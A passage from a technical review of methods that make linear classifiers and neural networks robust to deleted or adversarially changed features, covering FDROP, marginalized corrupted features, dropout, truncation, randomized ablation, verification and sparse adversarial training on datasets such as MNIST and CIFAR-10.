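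FDROP may have been at a further disadvantage because Dekel and colleagues trained it with stochastic gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the optimum.

### What changed between 2008 and 2009

In the 2008 conference version, Dekel and colleagues made a stronger claim about spam. They repeated the random-deletion protocol with 50 training examples, on SpamBase and on the digits 4 and 7, and reported that their linear program had "a clear and substantial advantage" over FDROP and the SVM. In the journal version, with much larger training sets and the greedy adversary, the advantage over FDROP on spam is gone. Both results can be true, since the advantage may depend on having little training data and random damage. But the later test is more careful, because they ran FDROP on the same data instead of relying on Globerson and Roweis's reported results, as they had in 2008.

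For the digits, that earlier comparison is hard to interpret. Globerson and Roweis had published an error curve for the digits 4 and 7 only for 50 deletions. Their curve for 0 to 150 deletions is an average over 12 pairs. Dekel and colleagues show an FDROP curve over that full range without explaining where it comes from. If it is the average, they compared their result on one pair with FDROP's average over 12.

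The 2008 tests with the greedy adversary used only the SVM as a baseline. Because of computing limits, Dekel and colleagues also had to split the training data into chunks, solve the linear program on each chunk and average the weights, whereas the Perceptron and the SVM trained on all the data. The linear program still did about as well as the Perceptron, and sometimes better. The journal version introduced a faster solver to address the computing limits.

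### What the feature values conceal

To set the values, Dekel and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For each feature they considered every rule of the form "the feature is above c", and took the highest mutual information between such a rule and the label in the training data:

v_j = (1/Z)·max over c of I([x_j > c]; y),

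where Z scales the values so that they add up to d.

Suppose two digits are equally common, and a pixel is dark in 90% of the images of one and 10% of the images of the other. Knowing whether that pixel is dark gives 0.53 bits of information about the label. A second pixel, dark in 60% and 40% of the images, gives only 0.03 bits. Deleting the first pixel would count about 18 times as much toward the adversary's deletion limit as deleting the second.

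In the 2008 tests on MNIST, N went no higher than 50. N limits the total value of the pixels the adversary can attack, not their number. The values add up to 784, and pixels that carry no information have a value of zero, so the informative ones must average more than 1. If 100 pixels shared all the value equally, each would be worth 7.84, and at N = 50 the adversary could attack only six of them.

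In 2008, Dekel and colleagues used equal feature values, the more obvious choice, for one of two runs on SpamBase and mutual-information values for the other. They plotted the first run up to N = 6 and the second up to N = 14, so the two settings may not have been as interchangeable as the later paper suggests. For MNIST they used only mutual-information values, which they called a natural choice because corner pixels are always zero and carry no information about the digit.

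That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a pixel that is always zero contributes nothing to the margin, so an adversary gains nothing by deleting it, whatever value it is assigned. The assigned values matter because they limit how many pixels in the middle of the image the adversary can delete. Dekel and colleagues are more candid in the journal version, where they write that with equal values the adversary could "completely devastate" their own classifiers on MNIST, as well as the SVM and FDROP, even when N is small.

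This admission matters more for the digit results than any difference between the curves. The success of Dekel and colleagues' methods on MNIST depends on informative pixels counting for more against the adversary's deletion limit. That fits a camera with more reliable sensors in the middle, as they suggest, but an ordinary camera can lose a central pixel as easily as one in the corner, and an attacker would choose the central ones first. The admission also affects FDROP, which counts every deletion equally. The calculation that 50 deletions out of 784 require an intact margin of only 1.07 assumed that evidence was spread evenly over all the pixels, and no method came close to achieving that on real digits.

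Globerson and Roweis tested their digit classifiers on random deletions. They also published pictures of digits with 50 adversarially deleted pixels, but gave no error rate for them. So neither group reported an MNIST classifier that withstands an adversary that can choose which few pixels to delete.

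## Worst-case training against training on random deletions

In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) object to the worst-case methods of Globerson and Roweis and of Dekel and Shamir. They consider the worst case unlikely in practice, because features that fail by accident rarely fail in the most harmful combination, and they train for the average case instead. They also call the worst-case methods complex and computationally demanding. A longer version of the paper, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014), adds that these methods do not work with a variety of classifiers and kinds of corruption.

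### How far the average is from the worst

The five features in the example from earlier sections contribute 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, for a margin of 2.5. Deleting two features at random removes two fifths of the margin on average, leaving 1.5, while deleting the worst pair leaves 0.4. Only two of the ten possible pairs bring the margin below 1, so the average hinge loss is 0.08, compared with 0.6 in the worst case.

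In this example, random deletion picks the worst pair of features once in ten draws on average. If 10 of the 784 pixels in a digit image were deleted, it would pick a single worst set about once in 2×10²² draws.

Preparing for such a rare event can reduce accuracy the rest of the time. In the spam example from the first section, classifier A relies mainly on the word "hurricane", while classifier B gives "hurricane" and "donate" equal weight. Suppose the training set has two of the spam emails for every legitimate charity newsletter. The total hinge losses on these three emails are as follows.

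| Words deleted from each email | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| one of the three at random | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| the most harmful one | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Worst-case training selects B, although A has the lower loss both on intact emails and when a random word is deleted. B would have the lower average loss under random deletion only if spam emails outnumbered newsletters by more than four to one.

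### Averaging without making copies

The obvious way to prepare a classifier for random deletions is to train it on many damaged copies of each example, but this multiplies the size of the training set. Van der Maaten and colleagues instead calculate the average loss over infinitely many copies directly from the intact example. They call the method *marginalized corrupted features* (MCF), because averaging over a random quantity is also called marginalizing it out.

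Suppose each feature disappears independently with probability q, and each surviving feature is divided by 1 − q. The rescaling keeps the average value of feature j at x_j, so a classifier's average score on the damaged copies equals its score on the intact example. The variance of the damaged feature is

(1 − q)·(x_j/(1 − q))² − x_j² = q/(1 − q)·x_j².

With the squared loss, (w·x − y)², the average loss over all damaged copies is the loss on the intact example plus the variance of the score. Because the features disappear independently, their variances add up. Summed over the training set, and without a bias, the objective is

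Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)² + q/(1 − q)·Σ_j w_j²·Σ_i x_ij².

The second term is a penalty on the squared weights, like the L2 penalty, but it counts each weight in proportion to the size of its feature in the data. Adding Gaussian noise of the same variance to every feature would give the ordinary L2 penalty instead. (The 2014 paper prints the factor as q(1 − q) in its formula for the best weights, which conflicts with its own table of variances. The printed factor would also make the penalty weaker as q rises above ½.)

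Globerson and Roweis criticised the L2 penalty for not depending on the data. The MCF penalty does depend on the data, because it uses w_j²·x_ij², the square of feature j's margin contribution. In the earlier two-feature example, where feature 1 equals the label and feature 2 equals one tenth of it, feature 1 contributes 99% of the margin under an L2 penalty. With q = ½, MCF gives the weights ⅓ and 10/3, so both features contribute ⅓. FDROP's weights for the same data, 1 and 10, have the same ratio.

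Feature 2 is weak here only in that its values are small. If it often indicated the wrong label, training with the squared loss would keep its weight small.

The MCF penalty still differs from the worst-case loss because it includes every contribution, even those that push the score towards the wrong label. FDROP's adversary removes only the K contributions that most favour the correct label.

For squared loss, reweighting the features before training gives the same classifier. Dividing each feature by the square root of Σ_i x_ij² turns the MCF penalty into an ordinary L2 penalty with strength q/(1 − q), so a standard method can train the classifier on the rescaled data. In 2009, Kołcz and Teo also proposed reweighting features to make spam filters more robust.

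### Cost and choice of loss

Solving one system of d linear equations gives the exact solution to the squared-loss problem. With 10,000 images of 784 pixels and a billion operations per second, this takes about six seconds, while Dekel and colleagues' interior-point solver takes about four hours. The complaint about computing time is therefore fair for their linear program and for FDROP's original quadratic program. It is weaker against the bundle method, which would need only a few seconds on the same data.

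Other losses take more work. For the exponential loss, e^(−margin), independence turns the average into a product with one factor per feature:

Π_j (q + (1 − q)·e^(−y·w_j·x_j/(1 − q))).

The average log loss has no such formula, so van der Maaten and colleagues minimise an upper bound, the logarithm of one plus this product. Computing the gradient takes about twice as long as usual for the exponential loss and ten times as long for the log loss. Training time still grows linearly with the number of examples.

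The method also works with other kinds of corruption. For word counts, one can replace each count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is that count, which leaves no noise level to choose.

However, MCF as published in 2013 and 2014 does not cover the hinge loss, which both FDROP and the SVM use. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, filled this gap with an approximation. When many features contribute to the score, the margin under random deletion is close to normally distributed. Its standard deviation σ is the square root of q/(1 − q)·Σ_j w_j²·x_j². If u is one minus the intact margin, the average hinge loss is then approximately

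u·Φ(u/σ) + σ·φ(u/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. This function is smooth and convex in the weights, so standard gradient methods can minimise it. Torkamani recommends the approximation when examples have at least about ten non-zero features on average, which rules out some small panels of medical tests.

### Gains on intact data

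Training on random deletions can help even when nothing is missing at test time. Van der Maaten and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, using about 2,000 training reviews per product type and 20,000 word features. MCF reduced the error on intact test reviews by up to 22% relative to the same classifiers with only an L2 penalty. The best deletion probability was about 0.8 or 0.9, and the error rose steeply above 0.9.

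A random deletion does far less harm than a chosen one, so a deletion probability of 0.9 is less extreme than it seems next to FDROP's best K of 10 to 20 on digit images. The researchers suggest that few words in a review express an opinion, so heavy deletion makes the classifier less sensitive to the irrelevant ones. In many of these experiments the best additional L2 penalty was zero, which indicates that MCF already regularised the classifier.

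On the book reviews, training on explicit damaged copies gave lower error as the number of copies per review increased, but MCF, which averages the loss exactly over the random damage, had the lowest error.

### The test on handwritten digits

Van der Maaten and colleagues compared their method with FDROP on MNIST. They trained on all 60,000 training images and all ten digits, whereas Globerson and Roweis had used 100 images at a time to separate two digits. They set each pixel in the 10,000 test images to zero with a fixed probability, and varied that probability from 0 to 90%. The comparison included MCF with squared, exponential and log loss, the same three losses without MCF, an ordinary hinge-loss classifier, and FDROP.

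For each deletion level, they tuned the regularisation and MCF's q on a small validation set with the same level of deletion. Like Globerson and Roweis's tuning, this assumes that the user knows how many pixels will fail.

With half of the pixels deleted, MCF improved performance by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the log loss, compared with the same losses without MCF. These figures are presumably reductions in error, but the papers show the error rates only as curves. MCF with the log loss did better than FDROP at every deletion level, while the squared and exponential versions did better only when many pixels were missing. FDROP improved only modestly on the ordinary hinge loss.

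The difference in loss functions does not explain why MCF did better than FDROP. Without any protection, FDROP's hinge loss did better on these data than MCF's log loss. But the papers do not report which values of K were tried for FDROP or how its training problem was solved, which matters with 60,000 images.

The test deletions were random and independent, as MCF assumes. The researchers conclude that it is better to consider the average case than the worst case when features fail at test time. Their experiment supports this for random failures, but it was unlikely to favour a method designed for worst-case deletions. They did not test any of the classifiers against an adversary who chooses which pixels to delete.

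Random deletion of pixels also does only mild damage to a linear classifier. If the classifier has no bias term, deleting a random half of the pixels halves the margin on average but does not change the sign of that average. The prediction changes only if the deletions happen to remove much more of the evidence for the predicted class than of the evidence against it.

### Dropout

*Dropout* applies the same idea to neural networks. A neural network computes layers of intermediate features, called hidden units, from its inputs. At each training step, dropout sets a random selection of inputs or hidden units to zero. Hinton and colleagues proposed this in 2012 to prevent units from relying too heavily on one another. The concern resembles Globerson and Roweis's worry about a classifier that depends on one pixel.

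In a network with several non-linear layers, the average over all deletions generally has no simple formula, so training samples new deletions at each step. Dropout also usually has a different aim, which is mainly to improve accuracy on intact data. Deleting hidden units in training does not correspond to a sensor failing in use.

For linear classifiers with the log loss, Wager and colleagues showed in 2013 that dropout acts approximately as a penalty. In the notation used here, each example adds

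½·p(1 − p)·q/(1 − q)·Σ_j w_j²·x_ij²,

where p is the classifier's predicted probability that the label is +1. This is the squared-loss penalty with an extra factor for the classifier's uncertainty. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a completely uncertain prediction but only about 0.01 at 99% confidence, so the penalty depends mostly on doubtful examples. FDROP also disregards an example once its margin is large enough, but its test is whether the margin survives the worst K deletions.

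### Adversaries who choose the odds

Some methods combine random damage with an adversary. In *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM using Stochastic Adversaries*, Livni, Crammer and Globerson (2012) let the adversary choose the distribution of the noise, then draw the actual damage from it at random. With two classes, their training problem is equivalent to the SVM. They conclude that random perturbations have advantages over deterministic ones as a model for training.

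Ginodi's earlier thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), supervised by Globerson, helps to explain the connection with the SVM. It replaces each training example with a cloud of Gaussian noise and minimises the average hinge loss over the cloud. The adversary chooses the cloud's shape, subject to a limit s² on its total variance. The noise affects a linear classifier only through the score, so the most harmful cloud lies entirely along the direction of w, which gives the score a standard deviation of s·‖w‖. The resulting loss has the same form as Torkamani's formula, with s·‖w‖ in place of σ, and it penalises long weight vectors much as an SVM does. In Ginodi's experiments, the method performed as well as an SVM and sometimes slightly better.

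This adversary models missing features poorly because its noise does not depend on the size of each feature. The resulting penalty therefore has the same weakness that led Globerson and Roweis to seek an alternative to L2 regularisation.

FDROP can be seen as training on random deletions. As the section on duality explained, its adversary does equally well if it announces in advance deletion probabilities that add up to K for each example. The adversary chooses these probabilities in FDROP, whereas in MCF the practitioner sets them, normally using the same q for every feature and every example.

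A designer who can measure how often each feature fails has little reason to train against the worst case. Van der Maaten and colleagues give the example of a search engine that drops a feature whenever computing it takes too long. Its operators can record how often this happens and set each feature's deletion probability q to match. The same applies to sensors of known reliability. But MCF assumes that features fail independently, so matching each feature's failure rate is not enough if a power cut disables a whole group of sensors at once.

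### Opponents who choose the features

A low average loss under random deletion gives no useful guarantee against an opponent. There are about 1.7×10¹³ ways to delete 10 of 100 features, so the average loss over all of them can be 0.01 even if one of them has a loss of more than 100 billion.

Suppose 10 of an example's 100 features contribute 0.2 each to the margin, the others contribute nothing, and there is no bias. If each feature is deleted independently with probability ½, about 50 are deleted, but at least one of the 10 survives and keeps the margin positive in 1,023 out of 1,024 cases. An adversary can reduce the margin to zero by deleting those 10. Training on random deletions would encourage the classifier to use the other features if they were informative, which may well help against an adversary too, but its objective does not limit the damage from the worst set of deletions.

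Torkamani compared the effects of worst-case and random changes on classifiers for synthetic networks, political blogs and Reuters news articles, all with binary features. The classifiers included an ordinary SVM, the worst-case method of Teo and colleagues, and a new worst-case method that labels linked documents together. An adversary could switch features on or off, up to a budget of 25% of the features present in the data. When the adversary knew the weights and chose the most harmful changes, the classifiers' performance differed widely, and the new method consistently did best. When the changes were random, all the classifiers remained nearly as accurate as on intact data, including those trained without protection. A classifier can therefore perform well under random changes and still fail against an adversary that knows its weights.

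The same experiments suggest that training for the worst case need not reduce accuracy much. Tuning the new method for an adversary with a 20% budget raised its error on intact data by less than 1% on the synthetic networks and the Reuters articles, and slightly lowered it on the blogs. But these problems were small, with 30 to 200 features, and the new method also used the links between documents, which the adversary could not change. An ordinary linear classifier on images may lose more accuracy.

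Worst-case training also helped in a test without an adversary. Torkamani trained classifiers on political blogs from 2004 and tested them on snapshots from every year between 2003 and 2013. A classifier trained to withstand a limited number of changes to words and links was about as accurate as an ordinary one in 2004, but often had a substantially lower error rate in other years. No adversary drives changes in political vocabulary, and changes to different words aren't independent, so neither the worst-case model nor the random-deletion model describes them exactly. Worst-case training may still help because it discourages reliance on a few fashionable words.

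Torkamani nevertheless defends training on random deletions as a response to some attackers. Many attackers do not know the classifier's weights or lack the computing power to find the best attack, so they try many random changes and hope that one gets through. Minimising the average loss is a reasonable defence against them. It becomes less reliable if the attacker can submit test messages and see which ones the filter accepts, because the results gradually reveal which features matter.

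## What a linear classifier cannot do

The MNIST classifiers of Dekel and colleagues failed after a few deletions when all pixels had equal values. Such a failure can mean that the deletions removed information every classifier needs, in which case only better features will help. It can also mean that a linear rule could not use the remaining information, in which case a non-linear classifier may do better.

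### When no classifier can succeed

In the first section's spam example, deleting "hurricane" from the spam email leaves only "donate", which is also the only word in the charity's legitimate newsletter. A filter has to give both the same label, so with K = 1 no filter, linear or not, can correctly classify both the newsletter and every damaged version of the spam email. For this reason, classifier A failed on the damaged spam and classifier B failed on the newsletter.

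Deleting up to K features from each of two examples can make them identical if each has at most K non-zero features that differ from the other's. For instance, two black-and-white digits can become identical if each has at most K dark pixels that the other lacks. An adversary who can set any K features to any value can make two examples identical if they differ in at most 2K features, by changing half of the differing features in one and the rest in the other.

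Dekel and colleagues call redundancy a "necessary prerequisite" because examples of opposite classes must differ in more than K features, or the adversary can make them identical.

If no two examples with different labels in a finite training set can be damaged into the same input, a lookup table can classify every damaged training example correctly. It finds the examples that could have produced the input, all of which have the same label. The table is of little use on new examples, but it shows that any remaining failure on the training set comes from the type of classifier.

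### A limit of linear rules

Suppose every example of one class is (2, 2, 2), every example of the other is (1, 1, 1), and the adversary may set up to two features to zero. The average of the non-zero entries is still 2 for the first class and 1 for the second, so a rule that compares this average with 1.5 is always right.

No linear classifier is always right. Suppose one predicts the first class when the weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold t. To be right when only feature j survives, it must have 2w_j > t for the first class and w_j < t for the second. These conditions make t positive and every weight larger than t/2. The weighted sum for the intact example (1, 1, 1) therefore exceeds 3t/2, which is above t, so the classifier assigns this example to the first class when it belongs to the second.

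With equal weights, a linear rule gives the same score to one surviving 2 as to two surviving 1s, because both sum to 2. The averaging rule divides the sum by the number of non-zero entries, which gives 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

FDROP with K = 2 learns nothing from these data, because with one example of each class the total worst-case hinge loss is lowest, at 2, when all weights are zero. An ordinary SVM would separate the intact examples. With K = 1, equal weights of 1 separate the classes, giving the first a sum of at least 4 and the second a sum of at most 3. For d features, equal weights work if the larger value is more than d/(d − K) times the smaller one. With the three features here, that threshold is 1.5 for K = 1 and 3 for K = 2.

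### What value a deletion writes

Subtracting 1.5 from every feature before the deletions changes the two classes to (½, ½, ½) and (−½, −½, −½). If a deletion then writes a zero, the sum of the entries has the right sign as long as one feature survives, so a linear classifier is always right even with K = 2. Writing a zero after the shift is equivalent to writing 1.5 on the original scale, which favours neither class, whereas writing a zero on the original scale pushes the score towards the class with the smaller values.

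A dead pixel produces a zero before centring, and subtracting 1.5 then turns that zero into −1.5. The resulting rule is still linear in the damaged values, so the proof above applies to it. Centring therefore helps only if the system can identify the missing values and replace them with the mean. This is usually possible for tests a patient has not had, but not for words a spammer left out.

### Adapting to visible gaps

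A predictor that is given which features are missing can do more than replace them with their means. Rostamizadeh, Agarwal and Bartlett (2011), in *Learning with Missing Features*, let the weights depend on which features are present. Unlike FDROP, their method also learns from training examples with missing features.

They motivate it with two features, one that always predicts the label and one that is right 80% of the time. They argue that, with squared loss, no fixed weights do well both when the better feature is present and when it is missing. The gap is modest, though. If all values are ±1 and the better feature is missing half of the time, the best fixed weights have an average squared loss of 0.39, against 0.32 for weights that adapt to whether it is missing. For classification there is no gap, because fixed weights of 2 and 1 make no mistakes when the better feature is present and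 misclassify 20% of inputs when it is missing, which is the best possible. The (2, 2, 2) example is a better argument for adapting, because every fixed linear rule misclassifies some input in it.

Learning separate weights for every pattern of missing features is impractical when there are many features, because d features have 2^d patterns. Rostamizadeh and colleagues prove that, for most common losses, the regret after T examples can be at least of order 2^(d/4)·√T. Regret is the amount by which a learner's total loss exceeds that of the best rule chosen in hindsight. With 100 features, the average regret per example may not become small until T is well above 10^15.

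They therefore restrict how the weights may vary. Let z_j be 1 if feature j is visible and 0 if it is missing. The weight of feature i is then

w_i(z) = Σ_j A_ij·z_j,

where the learner chooses the d² numbers A_ij. Suppose three neighbouring temperature sensors each have a weight of 1, and the average of the outer two is a good estimate of the middle one. A suitable A raises the outer weights to 1.5 when the middle sensor fails, so the score hardly changes. A bias that depends on the gaps in the same way solves the (2, 2, 2) example. With all weights at 1 and a bias of −1.5 for each visible feature, the score is the sum of x_j − 1.5 over the visible features, which is the same as centring.

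The score is linear in A, so a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in A, and gradient descent works. The regret is at most 3RG√T, where R bounds the size of A and G bounds the size of the gradients, even if an adversary chooses the examples and which features are missing. However, regret is measured against the best fixed A, which may itself do badly.

One weakness is that the classifier corrects for each missing feature separately. For example, if the middle of three sensors is the only substitute for each outer one, and the middle sensor and one outer sensor both fail, the remaining sensor gets a weight of 1.5 but needs 3 to replace both. Adding an indicator for every pair of visible features would fix this, but A would then have about 240 million entries for a 784-pixel image.

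In *Classification with Low Rank and Missing Data*, Hazan, Livni and Mansour (2015) assume that the complete examples lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as when every patient is a mixture of a few typical patients, and that the visible features always determine the missing ones linearly. Some assumption like this is necessary because no method can predict the label if it equals a feature that is always hidden and unrelated to the others.

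Their algorithm never fills in the gaps. It uses a kernel that depends only on the features visible in both examples. If there are n of these, the kernel is

(1 + n + n² + … + n^(γ−1))·Σ_j x_j·x′_j,

where the sum runs over the n shared features and γ is a whole number that the user chooses. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary inner product with zeros in the gaps. With γ = 3, three shared features and an inner product of 2, the kernel is 13·2 = 26.

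The kernel corresponds to a larger set of features, one for each sequence of up to γ original features. Each new feature equals the value of the first original feature in its sequence if all the features in the sequence are visible, and zero otherwise. For γ = 2 these are the original features and the products x_i·z_j, which are what the matrix A multiplies. The kernel thus extends the idea of Rostamizadeh and colleagues to larger groups of features.

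Hazan and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the expected loss comes within any chosen ε of the loss of the best linear classifier that sees the complete data. The number of examples required depends on a parameter λ, which measures how reliably the visible features determine the rest. With 20 features, λ = ½ and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 10^22 examples for a typical loss. Hazan and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee has limited practical value and rely on large margins to reduce the number. An adversary can also break the assumption that the visible features determine the missing ones by deleting too many features.

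### One feature of unlimited size

An adversary who can set a feature to any value can flip the prediction of any linear classifier that gives that feature nonzero weight. In the earlier five-feature corruption example, feature 5 has a weight of only 0.4, and the other four features contribute 2.7 to the margin. Setting feature 5 to −7 changes its contribution to −2.8, which makes the margin −0.1 and flips the prediction.

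With K = 1 and no limit on the values, a linear classifier with any non-zero weight can be wrong on every example. A classifier with all its weights at zero always predicts the same label, so it is wrong half the time if the classes are equally common. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) gives an error of ½ for all linear classifiers, but under the paper's own definition only the constant classifier has that error.

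If the valid range of each feature is known, the system can clip values outside it, which leaves the bounded corruption discussed earlier. Delgosha and colleagues' remedy, truncation, does not need a known range because it ignores the K largest and K smallest contributions, and so discards any extreme value.

Suppose seven features contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2 to the margin, and K = 1. The ordinary margin is 1.4 and the truncated margin is 1.1. If the adversary changes the largest contribution to −100, the ordinary margin falls to −99.1. The truncated classifier discards the −100 and the 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.5, so its prediction is still correct.

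The adversary does the most harm to the truncated classifier by making K of the largest contributions hugely negative. Truncation discards these K terms and also the K largest of the others, so the remaining margin is the original total minus its 2K largest contributions. Corrupting K features without limit does exactly as much harm to a truncated classifier as deleting the 2K features with the largest contributions does to a linear one. FDROP with a budget of 2K therefore also trains weights for a truncated classifier that faces K unlimited corruptions, as long as 2K is less than d.

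### How much damage any classifier can absorb

Delgosha and colleagues analyse truncation on Gaussian mixtures, where each feature equals +μ_j in one class and −μ_j in the other, plus Gaussian noise. Suppose there are d independent features, each with μ_j = 1/√d and a noise variance of 1. Without an adversary, the best rule adds up the features and is wrong on 16% of examples. With truncation, the error under attack approaches the same 16% as d grows, provided K stays well below √(d/log d). If K is at least √d·log d, no classifier can do better than random guessing in the limit.

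The positive result requires a huge number of features. Even with a million features, the proven bound on the error is 37% for K = 1. For K = 10, the bound is 63%, which is worse than guessing.

The negative result applies to much smaller problems. The adversary considers each feature separately and leaves it unchanged if its value points towards the wrong class. If the value points towards the correct class, the adversary keeps it with probability e^(−2μ_j·|x_j|) and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. (One formula in the paper swaps these two probabilities.) The feature then has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label.

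On average, the adversary replaces about 0.8·√d features, which is about 80 when there are 10,000 features. A budget of 110 replacements is then almost always enough, and at that budget every classifier has an error of nearly 50%.

The argument works for any replacement value that does not depend on the class, so the adversary can write zeros. Deleting about 1% of the features can therefore reduce any classifier to guessing, even one that sees which features are missing. Having thousands of equally informative features does not prevent this. The noise in each feature here is far larger than its signal, so the adversary can delete the features whose noise happens to support the correct label. If the 10,000 features were exact copies of the label, the adversary would have to delete them all.

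In their 2022 paper, *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, the same researchers find that the threshold is also near √d for many other kinds of noise. Their classifier computes how strongly each feature favours one class over the other, and truncates these values instead of w_j·x_j.

Delgosha and colleagues also recommend discarding some informative features altogether. In their example, one feature has a mean of d^(−1/3) and the others have means proportional to d^(−1/2). By the exact calculation above, truncation tolerates budgets up to about d^(1/2) whether or not the classifier keeps the strong feature. They write that this limit falls to about d^(1/3) if the classifier keeps it, because their bound treats each change as if it affected the largest contribution, although only one feature contributes that much.

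The loss is substantial when the strong features together carry much of the signal. If the features that the adversary can erase account for half of the sum of the μ_j², the best achievable error rises from 16% to about 24%.

Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, apply truncation to the first layer of a neural network so that extreme inputs do not reach later layers. They combine it with adversarial training, which adds successfully attacked examples to the training data. They report that the combination protected their networks but adversarial training alone did not. Their image experiments used particular attacks, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

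### Voting on partial inputs

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction for a given input. One way to obtain a certificate is to take a vote among many predictions, each based on only a small part of the input.

Randomized ablation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) hides all but a few randomly chosen pixels and uses a classifier to label what remains. It repeats this many times and takes the most common label. An attacker can influence one of these labels only if at least one changed pixel is visible.

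Suppose each vote uses 50 of 784 pixels. If the attacker changes 5 pixels, at least one of them is visible in 28% of all possible votes. The attack can therefore lower the correct label's share by at most 28 percentage points, and a share above 78% on the intact image guarantees the prediction. With 10 changed pixels the share must exceed 98.5%, and with 11 no share is high enough. Showing fewer pixels lets the guarantee cover more changes but makes each vote less accurate.

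The method resembles training on random deletions, except that the deletions continue when the classifier is in use. Because it estimates the shares from a sample of votes, its certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) describe certificates from ablation as strong but say they require a lot of computation at prediction time.

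The randomized ablation certificate places no limit on the new values of changed pixels, so Beliaev and colleagues cannot be right that its guarantees vanish when those values may fall outside the normal range. Their claim may be true of robustness beyond the certified number of pixels.

Feature partition aggregation, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, replaces the random samples with fixed, disjoint groups of features. A separate model votes from each group, so changing one feature can affect only one vote. Suppose 49 models distinguish two digits, each using 16 of the 784 pixels, and 40 vote correctly. Changing 15 pixels can flip at most 15 votes, which leaves the correct digit ahead by 25 to 24. This certificate holds with certainty and needs only 49 predictions. But each model must classify the digit from just 16 pixels, so the method depends on redundancy among the features as much as worst-case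 training does.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

Verification leaves the network unchanged and tries to prove that changing any K pixels of a particular image would not alter the network's prediction. As with deletion, there are too many sets of pixels to check one by one.

The verifier's basic step is similar to FDROP's. It bounds the network's margin from below by a linear function of the pixels, then sorts the pixels to find the K that can lower this function most. If the bound stays positive, the prediction is safe. For larger K the bound is usually too loose, so Deng and colleagues split the possible pixel sets into smaller collections and bound each one separately. They split further where the bound fails, and solve the remaining cases exactly.

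Their program proved 2,799 of 3,189 cases (87.8%) for budgets of three to six pixels, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image for most networks. These cases exclude images for which an attack was already known, so 87.8% is not the share of all images that are safe. The table gives results for four of their 13 networks. The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns.

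| Data and type of network | Pixels changed | Images | Proved safe | No attack known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 6 | 100 | 29 | 46 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3 | 100 | 84 | 84 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 6 | 100 | 55 | 62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3 | 100 | 68 | 68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 6 | 100 | 4 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

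The fully connected MNIST network in the table was trained to resist few-pixel changes. It classifies images into ten digits, and for 90 of 100 images, no change to any three pixels can alter its prediction. Changes this small therefore leave most digits distinguishable, which suggests that if a linear classifier fails against them, the cause is the classifier.

These networks are tiny by current standards, with between 384 and about 35,000 neurons, but verifying them is still slow. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) compares its running times with those of an earlier verifier, CoVerD. The time fell from 19.6 to 3.5 minutes for one Fashion-MNIST image with five changed pixels, but only from 184 to 132 minutes for one of the harder CIFAR-10 images with three changed pixels.

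### Adversarial training and what tests can miss

For larger networks and budgets, the usual defence is adversarial training on images with a few changed pixels, which provides no certificates. Researchers instead measure *robust accuracy*, the share of images that a network classifies correctly both before and after their attacks. A better attack can only lower this number, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true one.

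*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows how far the number can fall in tests on two CIFAR-10 networks with 20 of the 1,024 pixels changed. The networks are known by their training methods, sAT and sTRADES.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD, better of two versions | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| All of these combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

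Both networks were trained against sPGD, which follows the gradient of the loss and accepts every step. They resist it partly because training made their gradients misleading. Sparse-RS changes random pixels without using gradients and keeps only the changes that help the attack. GRS, the paper's own attack, also keeps only helpful changes, but it uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try. Testing sAT with sPGD alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 40 percentage points.

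Even so, training on sparse attacks helps considerably. Under GRS, nine networks trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image kept only 3.1% to 11.8% robust accuracy at 20 pixels. An ordinary network's robust accuracy fell to 0.1% at 10 pixels. At least when pixel values stay within their normal range, Beliaev and colleagues' finding that adversarial training alone fails does not hold for these later methods.

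Training has also become faster. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a budget of 10. The most robust method trained for 5 hours and 40 minutes and reached 55.3% robust accuracy and 63.8% accuracy on intact images. A faster method, which computes each training attack in a single step, trained for 1 hour and 5 minutes and reached 52.2% and 65.3%.

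*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests five networks on ImageNet images of 50,176 pixels. None of the networks was trained on sparse attacks. By changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, GRS reduced the accuracy of the most robust network to 26.4% and that of an ordinary network to 3.3%.
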